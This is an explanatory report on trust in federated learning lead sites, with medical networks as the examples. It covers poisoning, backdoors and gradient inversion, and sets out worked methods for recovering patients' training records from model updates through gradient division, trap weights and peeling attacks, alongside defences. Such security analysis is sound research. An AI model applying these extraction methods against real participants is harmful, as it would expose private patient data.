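# Malicious or careless lead sites in federated learning: risks, safeguards and network design

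## How a federated network works and what the lead site controls

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model together without sending their data to a central store. Each trains the model on its own computers and sends back the changes to the model. Researchers at Google introduced the method around 2016 for mobile phones. Medical researchers began using it in 2018, because privacy law makes patient records hard to pool and hospitals are reluctant to share image collections that took them years to build.

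Federated learning usually needs a coordinator. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) repeats a widely used definition in which the parties work "under the coordination of a central server or service provider". Papers call this party the server, the aggregator or the coordinator. This report uses the term lead site to emphasise that an organisation runs the server. The participants are the organisations or devices that train on their own data.

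### One round among three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals want a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The model is a neural network, in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which outline it draws for a given scan. The lead site begins by sending every hospital a copy of the same model, called the global model.

Each hospital runs its copy on its own scans and measures how much the output differs from the outlines its radiologists drew. For each weight, the software calculates how quickly the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. These slopes, one per weight, make up the gradient. The software shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next batch of scans. After an agreed amount of local training, the hospital returns an update containing either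 gradients or the changed weights. The lead site combines the three updates into a new global model and sends it out again. Each such cycle is called a round, and a network may run dozens.

The most common rule for combining updates is federated averaging, a weighted average in which a site with more data counts for more:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}n_k$$

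Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights that hospital $k$ returns in the round, $n_k$ for its number of training cases, and $w_{t+1}$ for the new global model.

Take one weight that stands at 0.40 when the round starts. Hospital A has 100 cases and returns 0.70, hospital B has 300 and returns 0.50, and hospital C has 600 and returns 0.35. Their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new value is

$$0.1\times0.70+0.3\times0.50+0.6\times0.35=0.43$$

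The lead site does the same for every other weight in the model. It has seen all three figures (0.70, 0.50 and 0.35), while each hospital knows only its own figure and the result. The result would have been about 0.52 if the lead site had counted the hospitals equally, and 0.55 if it had left out hospital C. No hospital could tell from its own figure and the result which rule the lead site had used.

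Behind the averaging lies a shared goal, which Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020), in *The future of digital health with federated learning*, write as the minimum of a weighted sum of the participants' errors:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,L_k(w)$$

$L_k(w)$ is the model's error on site $k$'s data, and $a_k$ is that site's weight. The more training each site does between exchanges, the weaker the guarantee that the procedure reaches this minimum. The choice of $a_k$ also affects which sites' patients the model will serve well.

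In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026) linked hospitals in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague to predict a cognitive test score from brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Brussels had 96 images, Greifswald 756 and Prague 2,424. In each round the server picked two of the three sites and weighted them by size, which gave Brussels about 4% of the average when paired with Prague and 11% when paired with Greifswald. The final model missed the true score by an average of 10.7 points in Brussels and 9.0 in Prague, and its predictions for Brussels showed no statistically significant correlation with the real scores. Denissen and colleagues suspect both the low weighting and differences in scanners and patients between the centres, but their experiment cannot separate these causes.

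### The lead site's powers

The lead site has influence at other steps besides averaging. The table lists its powers at each stage of a project.

| Power, in order of use | What it covers | Who else could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task and architecture | What the model predicts, its structure, the training plan | A steering group of participants |
| Admitting and sampling participants | Who may join, and whose updates count in a given round | A membership committee; an independent body that vouches for identities |
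| Supplying code and starting weights | The program that runs beside the records, and the first global model | A software supplier or open-source project, with review by participants |
| Receiving updates | What each participant returns, round by round | Another operator, who then gains the same view |
| Combining updates | The averaging rule, and any decision to reweight or drop a site | A separate operator, or the participants themselves |
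| Storing checkpoints | Saved copies of the global model from successive rounds | An agreed custodian |
| Releasing the final model | Which version goes out, to whom and on what terms | A vote of the participants or an access committee |

In the three-hospital network, most of this was in a few files on one computer, the server. It held the model's architecture, a plan with the number of rounds and a list of expected participants. The server was in the same office as the computer that trained on the Brussels data, so the lead site was also a participant, as often happens when a research group starts a network. The team also used a command-line tool to work on remote computers. This access is separate from averaging, and a reviewer could easily overlook it.

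Code supply deserves the closest look because it is the only power in the table that reaches the patient records themselves. Updates are numbers derived from patient data, but the training program opens the actual scans. If the lead site writes that program carelessly or dishonestly, it could send out more than the protocol allows. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain tumour competition whose rules address this risk. Messages between site and server may carry model parameters, performance figures and technical metadata, but no images, annotations or other case-level records.

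The same competition shows how far organisers can divide control. They fix the architecture, the starting checkpoint and the assignment of cases to sites. Competing teams write only two files, one for local training and one for aggregation, and the organisers check every other file against a list of digital fingerprints. Teams can start from weighted averaging, a median or an average that limits extreme values. The choice matters because the 26 sites hold between 4 and 542 training cases each, so plain averaging by size would give the largest site about 135 times the influence of the smallest. However, the competition runs in a simulator on prepared data, so nobody has to negotiate with hospital security departments.

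Receiving and combining are harder to separate. On an ordinary server, the machine that computes the average must first hold the individual updates, and moving the job to another company only changes who sees them. Cryptography or protected hardware can limit what the operator sees. In a peer-to-peer network, which Rieke and colleagues describe as the main alternative in healthcare, participants exchange models directly and each does its own combining. Where there is a lead site, every participant still receives the global model and can keep checkpoints, but only the lead site can build up a record of each participant's updates alongside the models that produced them.

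### Networks of institutions and networks of devices

How these powers are spread depends a good deal on who takes part. Some networks, called cross-silo, join a few institutions. The participants are known to one another, have signed agreements and have staff who can ask questions. In medicine, a university or hospital research group usually leads. Companies also use cross-silo networks. Rieke and colleagues describe Melloddy, a project in which ten pharmaceutical firms set out to train a shared drug-discovery model without showing one another their compounds.

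Cross-device networks consist of phones or other consumer hardware, sometimes millions of them. Google, Apple and Meta run such networks, and the company that provides the software or service is the lead site. Google has used its network to train features such as the next-word suggestions in its phone keyboard. A round can include thousands of phones. A phone typically joins only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and it may drop out partway through, so Google, among other measures, invites more phones than the round needs.

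In a device network, the lead site therefore has less control over who takes part than it does in a hospital network, but more control over nearly everything else. The same company can write the app, choose the model, run the server and release the result. A phone's owner can decline to take part and can inspect some of the code if the company has published it. A hospital can send its security officers to interview the lead site's team and can refuse to connect until it is satisfied with their answers. Daly and colleagues propose that phone users might let an organisation they trust, other than the service provider, choose which training tasks to permit. That would bring users closer to a hospital's position, but it is a goal for future systems.

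### The brain tumour federation

The best-documented hospital network grew out of a simulation. In *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, Sheller, Reina and colleagues (2018) applied federated learning to medical images for the first time, using an existing collection of brain tumour scans. They compared a central server with two schemes in which institutions trained the model in turn. A single pass from site to site performed poorly. Repeated passes did better but were less stable and harder to validate. The central server performed best, and the later federation gave this as its reason for adopting one.

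Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, then built a real federation for glioblastoma, an aggressive and rare brain cancer. They report data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents, but only 49 of those sites were hospitals that trained as live participants on their own private data. Another 16 had contributed 231 cases to a public collection, which entered the training as one additional node. The team kept the remaining six out of training so that it could test the model on their patients.

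The aggregation server was behind a firewall at the University of Pennsylvania. When a hospital connected, the server sent it a starting model that the team had trained on the public cases. The hospital trained the model for one epoch, meaning one pass through its training cases, and returned its update. The server averaged the updates, weighted by the size of each hospital's dataset, and sent the result back. The team saw no meaningful change after round 42 and stopped after 73 rounds. It then picked five single models and five sets of three from successive rounds, compared them on a central test set and released the final versions publicly. On patients from the six held-out sites, the model's outlines overlapped with the experts' 15% to 27% more than the starting model's did, depending on the part of the tumour.

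The lead site could not see the scans, which stayed at the hospitals, so the team discovered only after training that one hospital with 46 cases had faulty annotations. That site's unusually low scores revealed the problem. The hospitals had been able to read the source code before they connected. According to Penn Medicine, Intel provided software engineers and privacy expertise while the software was in development, so the university hosted the server but was not the only supplier of the code. The server averaged the hospitals' updates inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which was meant to keep them confidential even from the machine's operator.

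That network has ended. Spyridon Bakas, who led it from Pennsylvania, moved to Indiana University with his entire staff, according to IU School of Medicine's *AI that Learns without Borders*, and the group won a grant to lead a five-institution network on breast cancer risk. A second brain tumour study extends the work to patients who have already had treatment. RANO's *Federated Learning for Postoperative Segmentation of Treated glioblastoma (FL-PoST)*, the study's joining guide, lists Duke University, Indiana University and the Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology group as organisers, in collaboration with the engineering consortium MLCommons. Hospitals prepare and annotate their scans in advance, then train together within a two-week window. The new models had been built by July 2025, according to LIH's *Federated Learning boosts the performance of Brain Tumour Segmentation models* (2025),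 an announcement from a participating institute in Luxembourg.

The initiative has also run public competitions since 2021. One tested tumour-outlining programs at 32 institutions, where they performed well on average but failed markedly on some sites' data. The next edition, FeTS++ 2027, uses data from more than 3,500 patients and adds the task of telling two tumour types apart. Over these projects, the lead role has passed from one university to a group of organisations, and the software has changed. A hospital that joined early and wants to rejoin would have to ask again who runs the server and who wrote the code.

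The design of a federated network does not itself establish that the lead site can be trusted. Pati and colleagues describe theirs as a "collaborative network of trusted sites", in which hospitals established one another's identity through personal contact, and they list extraction of training data from models among the remaining threats. Denissen and colleagues put trust among all partners first in their list of requirements, ahead of hardware and software. Personal contact is impossible in a network of millions of phones, and Daly and colleagues concede that current systems offer little means of verifying what the server does. They add that a dishonest or compromised provider could study individual updates to infer private details about participants. A hospital in a federated network keeps its records, but it must still trust the lead site because it runs that site's program next to them,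 returns numbers computed from them and accepts a model it did not see being made.

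## Comparing the lead site with participants and outsiders

A hospital that has to trust a lead site can record how far it trusts that site in a threat model. Security engineers use threat models to state who might attack a system, what each attacker could see and change, and which attackers might work together. A claim that a network is private or secure means little without one, because a safeguard that stops one attacker may do nothing against another.

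### Writing the threat model

*Privacy and Security Controls*, part of a deployment guide from Singapore's GovTech agency, recommends defining trust boundaries, the points where data or code passes from one party's control to another's. For each boundary, the threat model should record what crosses it, who can access it and which safeguard protects it.

In the three-hospital network, hospital A sends updates to the lead site and receives the global model and the training program from it. The lead site's staff can read the updates, and so can anyone who administers its server, perhaps a cloud company. The hospital might then write: "The lead site may keep and study every update. It may send us an altered model. One other hospital may help it. It cannot break standard encryption." Any of these sentences may be wrong, but a reviewer can challenge each one and ask which safeguard deals with it.

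*Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), says designers can rarely predict with confidence whether real attackers will only watch or will also interfere. If they assume wrongly, a working system may have too little protection. Mat Weldon of the Office for National Statistics says in the same post that designing a new federated architecture is easier than testing one by attacking it.

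### Grades of lead site

A careless lead site means no harm and follows the protocol, but it leaves updates in an open folder, keeps checkpoints for years or gives too many staff the administrator's password. The threat model should assume that anything the site stores may reach an outsider. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns that attackers can compromise the whole system through its weakest link, and cautions against assuming that updates or trained models are anonymous.

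A passive lead site, called honest-but-curious or semi-honest in papers, also follows the protocol but studies what it receives. It may try gradient inversion, an attempt to recover training records from an update. If the network uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the lead site receives the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Otherwise, it sees each update separately. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) assumes secure aggregation, so its passive server sees only combined updates.

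A lead site can also favor itself without breaking any written rule. For example, it could weight hospitals equally or by size, depending on which suits its own patients, and defend either choice. It could select the final checkpoint that scores best on its own scans, or start using the model months before the other sites get a copy. Proof that it followed the protocol would not reveal any of this. The participants' best remedy is to set the weighting and selection rules before training starts.

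A malicious lead site breaks the agreed procedure. While averaging, it can give some participants too much weight, drop the updates of others or alter updates before combining them (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026, *PRoVeFL*). *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of attacks that recover training data, adds model inconsistency, in which the lead site sends different models to different participants in the same round.

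The word "malicious" covers a range of assumptions, so the threat model should list the powers the lead site is assumed to have. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes a server that alters the weights it sends out, and participants that apply them without checking. That server cannot add layers to the model, and it has no information about the participants' data beyond the range of each input. Several earlier attacks relied on adding layers or on knowing more about the data.

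Another useful distinction is between attacks on secrecy and attacks on correctness. Computer scientists call a party Byzantine if it may behave in any way. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses "privacy-Byzantine" for attackers that try to uncover updates and "integrity-Byzantine" for those that try to falsify the result. A design can protect against only one of these. For example, ELSA, a scheme with two servers, keeps honest participants' updates private even if one server is malicious, but in the comparison by Kasyap and colleagues it offers no way to verify the result.

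An intruder who takes over the server gains the lead site's technical powers but is not bound by its contracts and has no reputation to protect. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) assumes an attacker that can read and inject network messages and obtain the private keys of any party it corrupts, but cannot break encryption or digital signatures. A participant may be unable to tell an intruder from a malicious lead site. However, the lead site's staff want to catch an intruder, so they have a reason to accept outside monitoring.

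Collusion gives the lead site information that it could not get alone. Suppose secure aggregation hides the three hospitals' updates in the earlier one-weight example, so the lead site learns only the weighted result, 0.43. If hospitals A and B reveal their contributions, 0.07 and 0.15, the lead site can subtract them to get hospital C's contribution, 0.21. Dividing this by C's share of 0.6 gives the exact value C returned, 0.35. For this reason, *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* assumes an attacker who controls both the server and a fraction of the participants. A lead site that decides who may join might not need to persuade real participants to collude, because it could enrol fake ones.

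### What each party can see and change

A participant can send a harmful update, an attack known as poisoning. An outsider can query the released model to try to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way by adding noise so that one person's data can change the result only slightly.

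| | Lead site | Participant | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Every update, or only the sum under secure aggregation; every global model | Its own data and updates; each global model it receives | The released model or its answers; network traffic, if unencrypted |
| What it can change | The global model, the averaging rule, the membership and often the training code | Its own data and updates | Inputs to the released model; messages on an unprotected network |
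| Whom it can target | One chosen participant, all of them, or the model's users | Mainly the model's users; other participants as a group | People whose records were in the training data; the model's users |
| Who could notice | Participants, if they can compare models or verify the result | The lead site, by screening updates or testing the model | Whoever operates the network or the released model |
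| Main defences | Secure aggregation, noise added before updates leave each site, verification, contracts | Caps on updates, screening, identity checks | Encryption, access control, differential privacy, limits on queries |

The lead site therefore threatens both the data and the model, and it can single out one hospital. A participant mainly threatens the model, by corrupting or taking it. Taking the model requires no skill, because participants can keep the global model. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool, whom RTAU interviewed, mention participants that take the model without contributing anything.

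GovTech advises revoking the certificates of participants that leave, which keeps them out of later rounds but does not recover their copies of the model. *FedThief* (2025) describes a more aggressive strategy, in which a participant sends updates that damage the shared model and combines several models of its own into a better one that it keeps.

### How far one participant can push the model

A participant can poison the model by mislabelling its training cases, or by training honestly and then putting any numbers it chooses in the update it returns. It may want to make the model perform badly in general or to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input.

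Suppose ten sites have equal weight, and each returns the change it wants to make to the global model. For one weight, the new value moves by

$$\Delta w=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the change that site $k$ requests. If the nine honest sites request no change, the tenth must send 10 to shift the average by 1.0. Plain averaging accepts this, however absurd the number is beside the others. The usual countermeasure is a cap, which papers call clipping. The lead site measures the length of each whole update (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) and shrinks any update that exceeds a limit $C$:

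$$\tilde u_k=u_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\right)$$

With $C=1$, the dishonest site's update of 10 counts as 1, and the average shifts by at most 0.1. The lead site computes the average itself, so it faces no such limit and can add 1.0, 10 or 1,000 to the global model.

The cap applies to each round separately, so a patient participant could push a weight by 0.1 in each of ten rounds, although honest sites would probably pull it back as they trained. Caps can also shrink honest updates. An update that moves a million weights by 0.002 each has a length of 2, so a cap of 1 would halve it.

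A participant's power to shift the model depends on its share of the average. In the multiple sclerosis network described earlier, Brussels supplied about 3.8% of the average when the server paired it with Prague. To shift a model weight by 1.0, Brussels would have had to send a change of about 26, while Prague would have needed only 1.04. If the lead site doesn't check case counts, a participant can gain influence by overstating its own.

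Kasyap and colleagues describe three other defences, which compare updates with one another. A trimmed mean sorts the ten requested changes for each weight, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the remaining eight. Krum, if it allows for one dishonest site, adds up each update's squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. FLTrust has the lead site train on its own small trusted dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. An unusual but honest hospital may look like an attacker under any of these rules. FLTrust also gives the lead site another power, because the lead site's data become the standard for judging the other sites' updates.

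### Inspection against secrecy

These rules need someone to examine individual updates, but protecting participants from the lead site means hiding those updates from it. A network that uses secure aggregation to restrain the lead site may therefore be unable to find a participant that is poisoning the model. GovTech's list of controls contains this conflict. GovTech recommends secure aggregation against a curious coordinator and "monitor update statistics" against a malicious participant, and acknowledges in the same guide that secure aggregation does not stop poisoned updates.

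Caps are the easiest defence to reconcile with secrecy, because a participant can prove cryptographically that its hidden update is within the limit. *Armadillo* (2025) uses this approach with a single untrusted server, which checks each participant's proof that it carried out every step correctly. However, an update within the limit can still be harmful.

Rules that compare updates are harder to run on hidden values. In *FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025), each participant splits its update into random-looking shares and gives one to every other participant. The participants subtract the shares from one another and send the results to the server, which reconstructs the difference between every pair of updates. The server uses Krum to pick out suspicious updates, then obtains the sum of the rest. But this gives the server enough to recover the updates themselves. If it keeps updates $A$, $B$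 and $C$, it knows $A-B$, $A-C$ and $A+B+C$, which add up to $3A$, apart from small rounding errors.

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether medians, trimmed means and similar rules can work with existing secure aggregation. Kasyap and colleagues avoid that obstacle by using several servers and a different kind of encryption. Participants multiply their encrypted updates by a shared secret number. Scaling preserves the order of the values, so the servers can decrypt and compare the scaled values without learning the originals. The team implemented Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust this way, and its system ran up to ten times faster than ELSA. The privacy guarantee requires at least one honest server, so participants still have to find a second organisation they trust.

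Systems that combine several protections remain rare. Kasyap and colleagues compare their system with 16 earlier ones. By their assessment, nine of the 16 tolerate a malicious server, and eight of those nine also tolerate malicious participants. Only two of the eight also keep updates private, resist poisoning and let participants verify the result.

### A participant that spies on the others

Researchers often distinguish participants that attack the model from lead sites that also attack the data. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, survey more than 200 papers and place poisoning under security and data leakage under privacy. But a participant can also attack the data. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) already considered one that follows the protocol while trying to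 reconstruct other participants' data.

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a participant that also sabotages training. This "maliciously curious client" poisons training because a poorly trained model tends to reveal more about the data. The lead site is honest, and the attacker works alone without seeing anyone else's update. The attacker compares the global models from two successive rounds to work out the combined gradient, then searches for images that would have produced that gradient. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the attacker uses only the global models that every participant receives.

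Ten simulated participants trained a small image classifier on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each held a different mix of categories and trained for five steps per round on batches of 100 images. In the first round, an attacker that only listened reconstructed images with an average pixel error as low as 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing. An older method, designed for a curious server, had errors of 0.41 and 0.43. The improvement came from a better reconstruction method, since the attacker had not yet poisoned anything.

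Poisoning added less. After ten rounds with the standard starting weights, planting a backdoor lowered the error from 0.291 to 0.278 for digits and from 0.392 to 0.388 for clothing. Sending reversed updates tended to help the attacker most, but it also cut the model's accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%, a drop that an attentive lead site would notice.

The results for defences are more worrying. When the attacker only listened, screening rules such as Krum and the median made reconstruction easier than it was with no defence. They also reduced accuracy on digits from 82.0% to between 59.2% and 74.7%. Yue and colleagues attribute the extra leakage to slower training and to fewer updates in the average. When participants added noise for differential privacy, more noise sometimes helped the attacker in the first 20 rounds, but later the strongest noise protected the data. Overall, Yue and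 colleagues report that a poorly chosen defence could improve the reconstructed images by 10–15%. Some defences did work in other cases. For example, the median blocked reversed updates on the clothing images.

The images were small, grey and simple, and the reconstructions were rough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these datasets, a plain grey square at the average brightness would have an error of about 0.31 for digits and 0.35 for clothing. The attacker also has no direct way to tell from the combined gradient whose image it has recovered. The study shows that a participant can threaten other participants' data, but not that one hospital could recover another's brain scans.

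Small rounds make a curious participant more dangerous. In the multiple sclerosis network, only two sites trained in each round. If either site knew both case counts, it could subtract its own weighted contribution from the new global model and calculate the other's update exactly. It would then know as much about that update as the lead site.

Yue and colleagues argue that assuming a fully compromised server is often unrealistic, because servers usually run in controlled environments and dishonest participants are easier to introduce. This is plausible for a break-in at a large company whose network anyone with a phone can join, but less convincing for ten hospitals that have vetted one another and depend on a server in a research group's office. The argument also doesn't cover a lead site that is itself dishonest or careless.

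### How two published threat models treat the coordinator

Singapore's guide, which GovTech's *Credits and Version History* (2026) dates to July 2026, is for networks of known organisations. In GovTech's *Reference Deployment at a Glance*, the coordinator has the usual powers, from selecting participants to storing checkpoints. The coordinator appears in only one of the threat table's seven rows, as honest-but-curious. No row covers a coordinator that alters the model or leaves out a participant's updates.

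A careless coordinator would come under "operational misuse", for which GovTech recommends limited access, change control and logs that nobody can edit. These measures would also help against an intruder, but would do less against a malicious coordinator that administers them itself. The table is for a starter deployment and suits a network whose members already have good reason to trust the coordinator's honesty. A network without that trust would need to add a row for malicious coordinators.

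FLUTE, an EU-funded project on prostate cancer, uses a broader threat model. HL7 Europe's *Threat model and attacks*, part of the project's draft requirements, explains that FLUTE builds on an earlier platform, TRUMPET. One of TRUMPET's threat models assumes that at least 80% of the parties are honest, counting the aggregator as one party alongside the data owners. FLUTE replaces the 80% with an adjustable fraction and assumes that dishonest parties may collude. It also offers a version that counts honest data instead of honest parties, so an aggregator with no data of its own is not counted.

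The 80% rule counts the aggregator and each hospital equally, although the aggregator has more power over the model. In a network of nine equal hospitals and one aggregator, the rule allows two dishonest parties. If both are hospitals and each update is capped at 1, together they can shift a model weight by about 0.22 per round. If one is the aggregator, it can set the weight to any value. In a network of three hospitals and an aggregator, the rule allows no dishonest parties, because even one would reduce the honest share to 75%. Adopting the rule in a network this small therefore means assuming that every party, including the lead site, is honest.

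FLUTE also considers a party that Singapore's table leaves out, the manufacturer of the processor that combines the updates. Some networks combine them in a trusted execution environment, a protected processor area like the one in the brain tumour federation. HL7 Europe treats the manufacturer as a possible attacker and suggests combining chips from several makers, so that the protection fails only if all of them are malicious.

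HL7 Europe's *Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer* lists 15 requirements for the project. Privacy against both curious and malicious parties has high priority, and logs that auditors can examine after a security incident have medium priority. None of the 15 would require the aggregator to prove to the hospitals that it had combined their updates correctly.

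## Estimating what a lead site can recover from updates

How much a lead site can recover from an update depends on the model's structure, how many records and training steps went into the update, and whether the lead site follows the protocol. A passive lead site can recover a record exactly with one division in the easiest case, but in harder cases researchers could not recover any recognisable images even when they gave themselves every advantage.

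### Reading a record off a fully connected layer

Neural networks process data in layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more adjustable number, the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and passes the total on. Otherwise it outputs zero, a rule known as ReLU. For an input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the total is

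$$z=w\cdot x+b$$

Let $L$ be the model's error on this record. The gradient contains one slope for each weight and one for the bias. Raising the bias by a tiny amount raises $z$ by the same amount, while raising weight $i$ by that amount raises $z$ by $x_i$ times as much. For an active neuron, therefore,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}=x$$

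The weight gradient divided by the bias gradient equals the input, as long as the bias gradient is not zero. If a patient's record is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the bias gradient is −0.5, the weight gradient is (−0.10, −0.45, −0.20), and dividing each number by −0.5 recovers the record. The lead site does not need the diagnosis or any other data. The division also works if the participant returns changed weights after one plain training step, because the step size multiplies both changes and cancels.

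If the fully connected layer is the model's first layer, $x$ is the record itself. Otherwise, $x$ is the output of earlier layers, and the lead site still has to reconstruct the record from that output.

Participants normally train on batches, and the gradient is an average over the batch. Suppose a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), activates the same neuron with a bias gradient of −0.3. Its own weight gradient is (−0.18, −0.03, −0.06). The lead site sees only the combined figures, and the division gives

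$$\frac{(-0.28,\,-0.48,\,-0.26)}{-0.8}=(0.35,\;0.60,\;0.325)$$

This is five eighths of the first record plus three eighths of the second, and it describes neither patient. If the second bias gradient were +0.3, the result would be (−0.4, 2.1, 0.7). The first two values are impossible for data scaled between 0 and 1, so the lead site would at least know that it had a mixture.

A layer may have a thousand neurons, however, and each is active for a different subset of the batch. To recover a record, the lead site needs only one neuron that no other record in the batch activates. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a passive lead site can find such neurons when batches are small, but is less successful as batches grow.

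*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) removes much of that limit. Once the lead site has recovered the first record from another neuron, it can run that record through its own copy of the model to calculate the record's contribution to the mixed neuron. Subtracting that contribution leaves (−0.18, −0.03, −0.06) and −0.3, which give the second record. Each subtraction may leave another record alone at some neuron, so the lead site can repeat the process through the batch. Subtracting a mixture by mistake would corrupt all later results, so the lead site first checks each candidate. It tries every possible label to see whether the model would produce the observed bias gradient, which it will for a real record with its true label but not for a mixture with any label.

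With this method, a passive lead site recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard image collection. It also recovered all 64 rows in a batch of smartphone motion data. The model was a two-layer network with random starting weights and 1,000 neurons in its fully connected first layer. Each participant sent the gradient of a single batch. Few image models start with a fully connected layer, but models for tables of measurements often do.

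The cascade starts with unusual records, because they activate neurons that other records don't. In the ImageNet tests, these were noticeably dark pictures. In a hospital, a patient with extreme laboratory values may therefore be more exposed than a typical patient.

### Searching for a record that fits the update

For other models, the lead site can search for the record. It starts from random noise, calculates the gradient that this made-up record would produce, and compares it with the gradient the participant sent. It then adjusts the made-up record to bring the two closer and repeats this, often around ten thousand times. In symbols,

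$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x}\; d\big(g(x),\,g^{*}\big)$$

where $g^{*}$ is the participant's gradient, $g(x)$ is the gradient that the guess $x$ would produce, and $d$ measures the distance between them. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that this core has hardly changed since the first such attack. Later versions mostly add hints about what a plausible image looks like, such as a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

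The search can fail because different batches may produce the same gradient. If the two records above had equal bias gradients of −0.5, the neuron's gradient would depend only on their sum, so two copies of their average, (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), would fit equally well. A large model has millions of slopes to narrow the choice, but a large batch also has more values to recover. Eighty colour images of 224 × 224 pixels contain about 12 million values, while the gradient of ResNet18, a common image model, has about 11 million. This comparison sets no strict limit because images are fairly predictable, but it shows why reconstruction quality falls as batches grow.

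Recovering data from an update is also harder when a hospital takes several training steps before sending it. A hospital with 600 cases and batches of 32 takes 19 steps to go through its data once, and the weights change after each step. The lead site knows the weights at the start and the end, but it has to estimate the ones in between, which affect the gradient of every batch after the first.

Batch normalisation statistics can also help the lead site reconstruct training data. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values by the mean and variance of the current batch. These layers also keep running averages of both statistics, which participants often return with the update. By default, the new average is 90% old value and 10% current batch, so if the lead site sent out a mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.1, the batch mean must have been 3.0. Valadi and colleagues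 used this calculation, which is exact for one local step, to improve their reconstructions. A federated network may be able to keep these averages local, but the attack also worked fairly well with estimates from other data.

*CENSOR* (2025) concludes that the threat from gradient inversion lies mostly in the first few epochs of training. Keeping the batch size secret is probably weak protection. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that their attack on fully connected layers generally worked at least as well when the attacker moderately overestimated the batch size.

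### What a malicious lead site gains by altering the weights

A passive lead site relies on some neuron happening to respond to only one record, but a malicious one can cause this by choosing the weights and biases that determine when a neuron is active.

The two records above have average values of 0.5 and 0.3. If the lead site gives a neuron three equal weights of one third and a bias of −0.4, the first record produces a total of 0.1, which activates the neuron, and the second produces −0.1, which does not. The lead site can then recover the first record exactly from the neuron's gradients, even though the participant trained on both. It does not know the averages beforehand, but it can set many neurons to different thresholds and see which ones separate the batch.

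Boenisch and colleagues developed an early version called trap weights. The lead site makes a neuron's positive weights slightly weaker than its negative ones, so that most neurons output zero for most records. From batches of 100 records, the attack exactly recovered more than half of the ImageNet images and more than 65% of the IMDB film reviews. It worked even when every record in the batch belonged to the same class, a case where the search method often fails. The lead site needed a fully connected ReLU layer, inputs scaled between 0 and 1, and one batch of similar data of its own. It could send the altered weights to one participant for one round while everyone else trained the normal model.

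### Attacks reported in 2026

Most image models begin with convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. Fully connected layers come only near the end, so division gives the lead site intermediate values instead of the image. Some earlier attacks inserted an extra layer at the front, which participants could notice. Others set the early layers to pass the image through unchanged, but ReLU removes negative values, which destroys about half the signal when inputs are centred on zero.

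*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the image from the intermediate values. The method relies on photographs compressing well, meaning that a small set of numbers describes most of a picture. Random weights in the first layer preserve enough information to tell compressible images apart, so the lead site can look for the most compressible image that would produce the recovered values. A later layer uses different thresholds to separate the records in the batch. The lead site can change weights but not the architecture, and it needs no sample of the participants' data.

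The team measured quality in decibels, where 20 corresponds to a typical pixel error of a tenth of the brightness range and 40 to a hundredth. For ImageNet, *ARES* averaged 104.9 at a batch size of 32, 90.7 at 64 and 41.6 at 256. For photographs of skin lesions, it averaged 120.9, 70.0 and 37.7 at the same batch sizes. The averages for the largest batches can be misleading, because a few perfect images can raise them a great deal. For example, if a third of the images scored 100 and the rest an unrecognisable 12, the average would be about 41. The networks were also small, with four layers.

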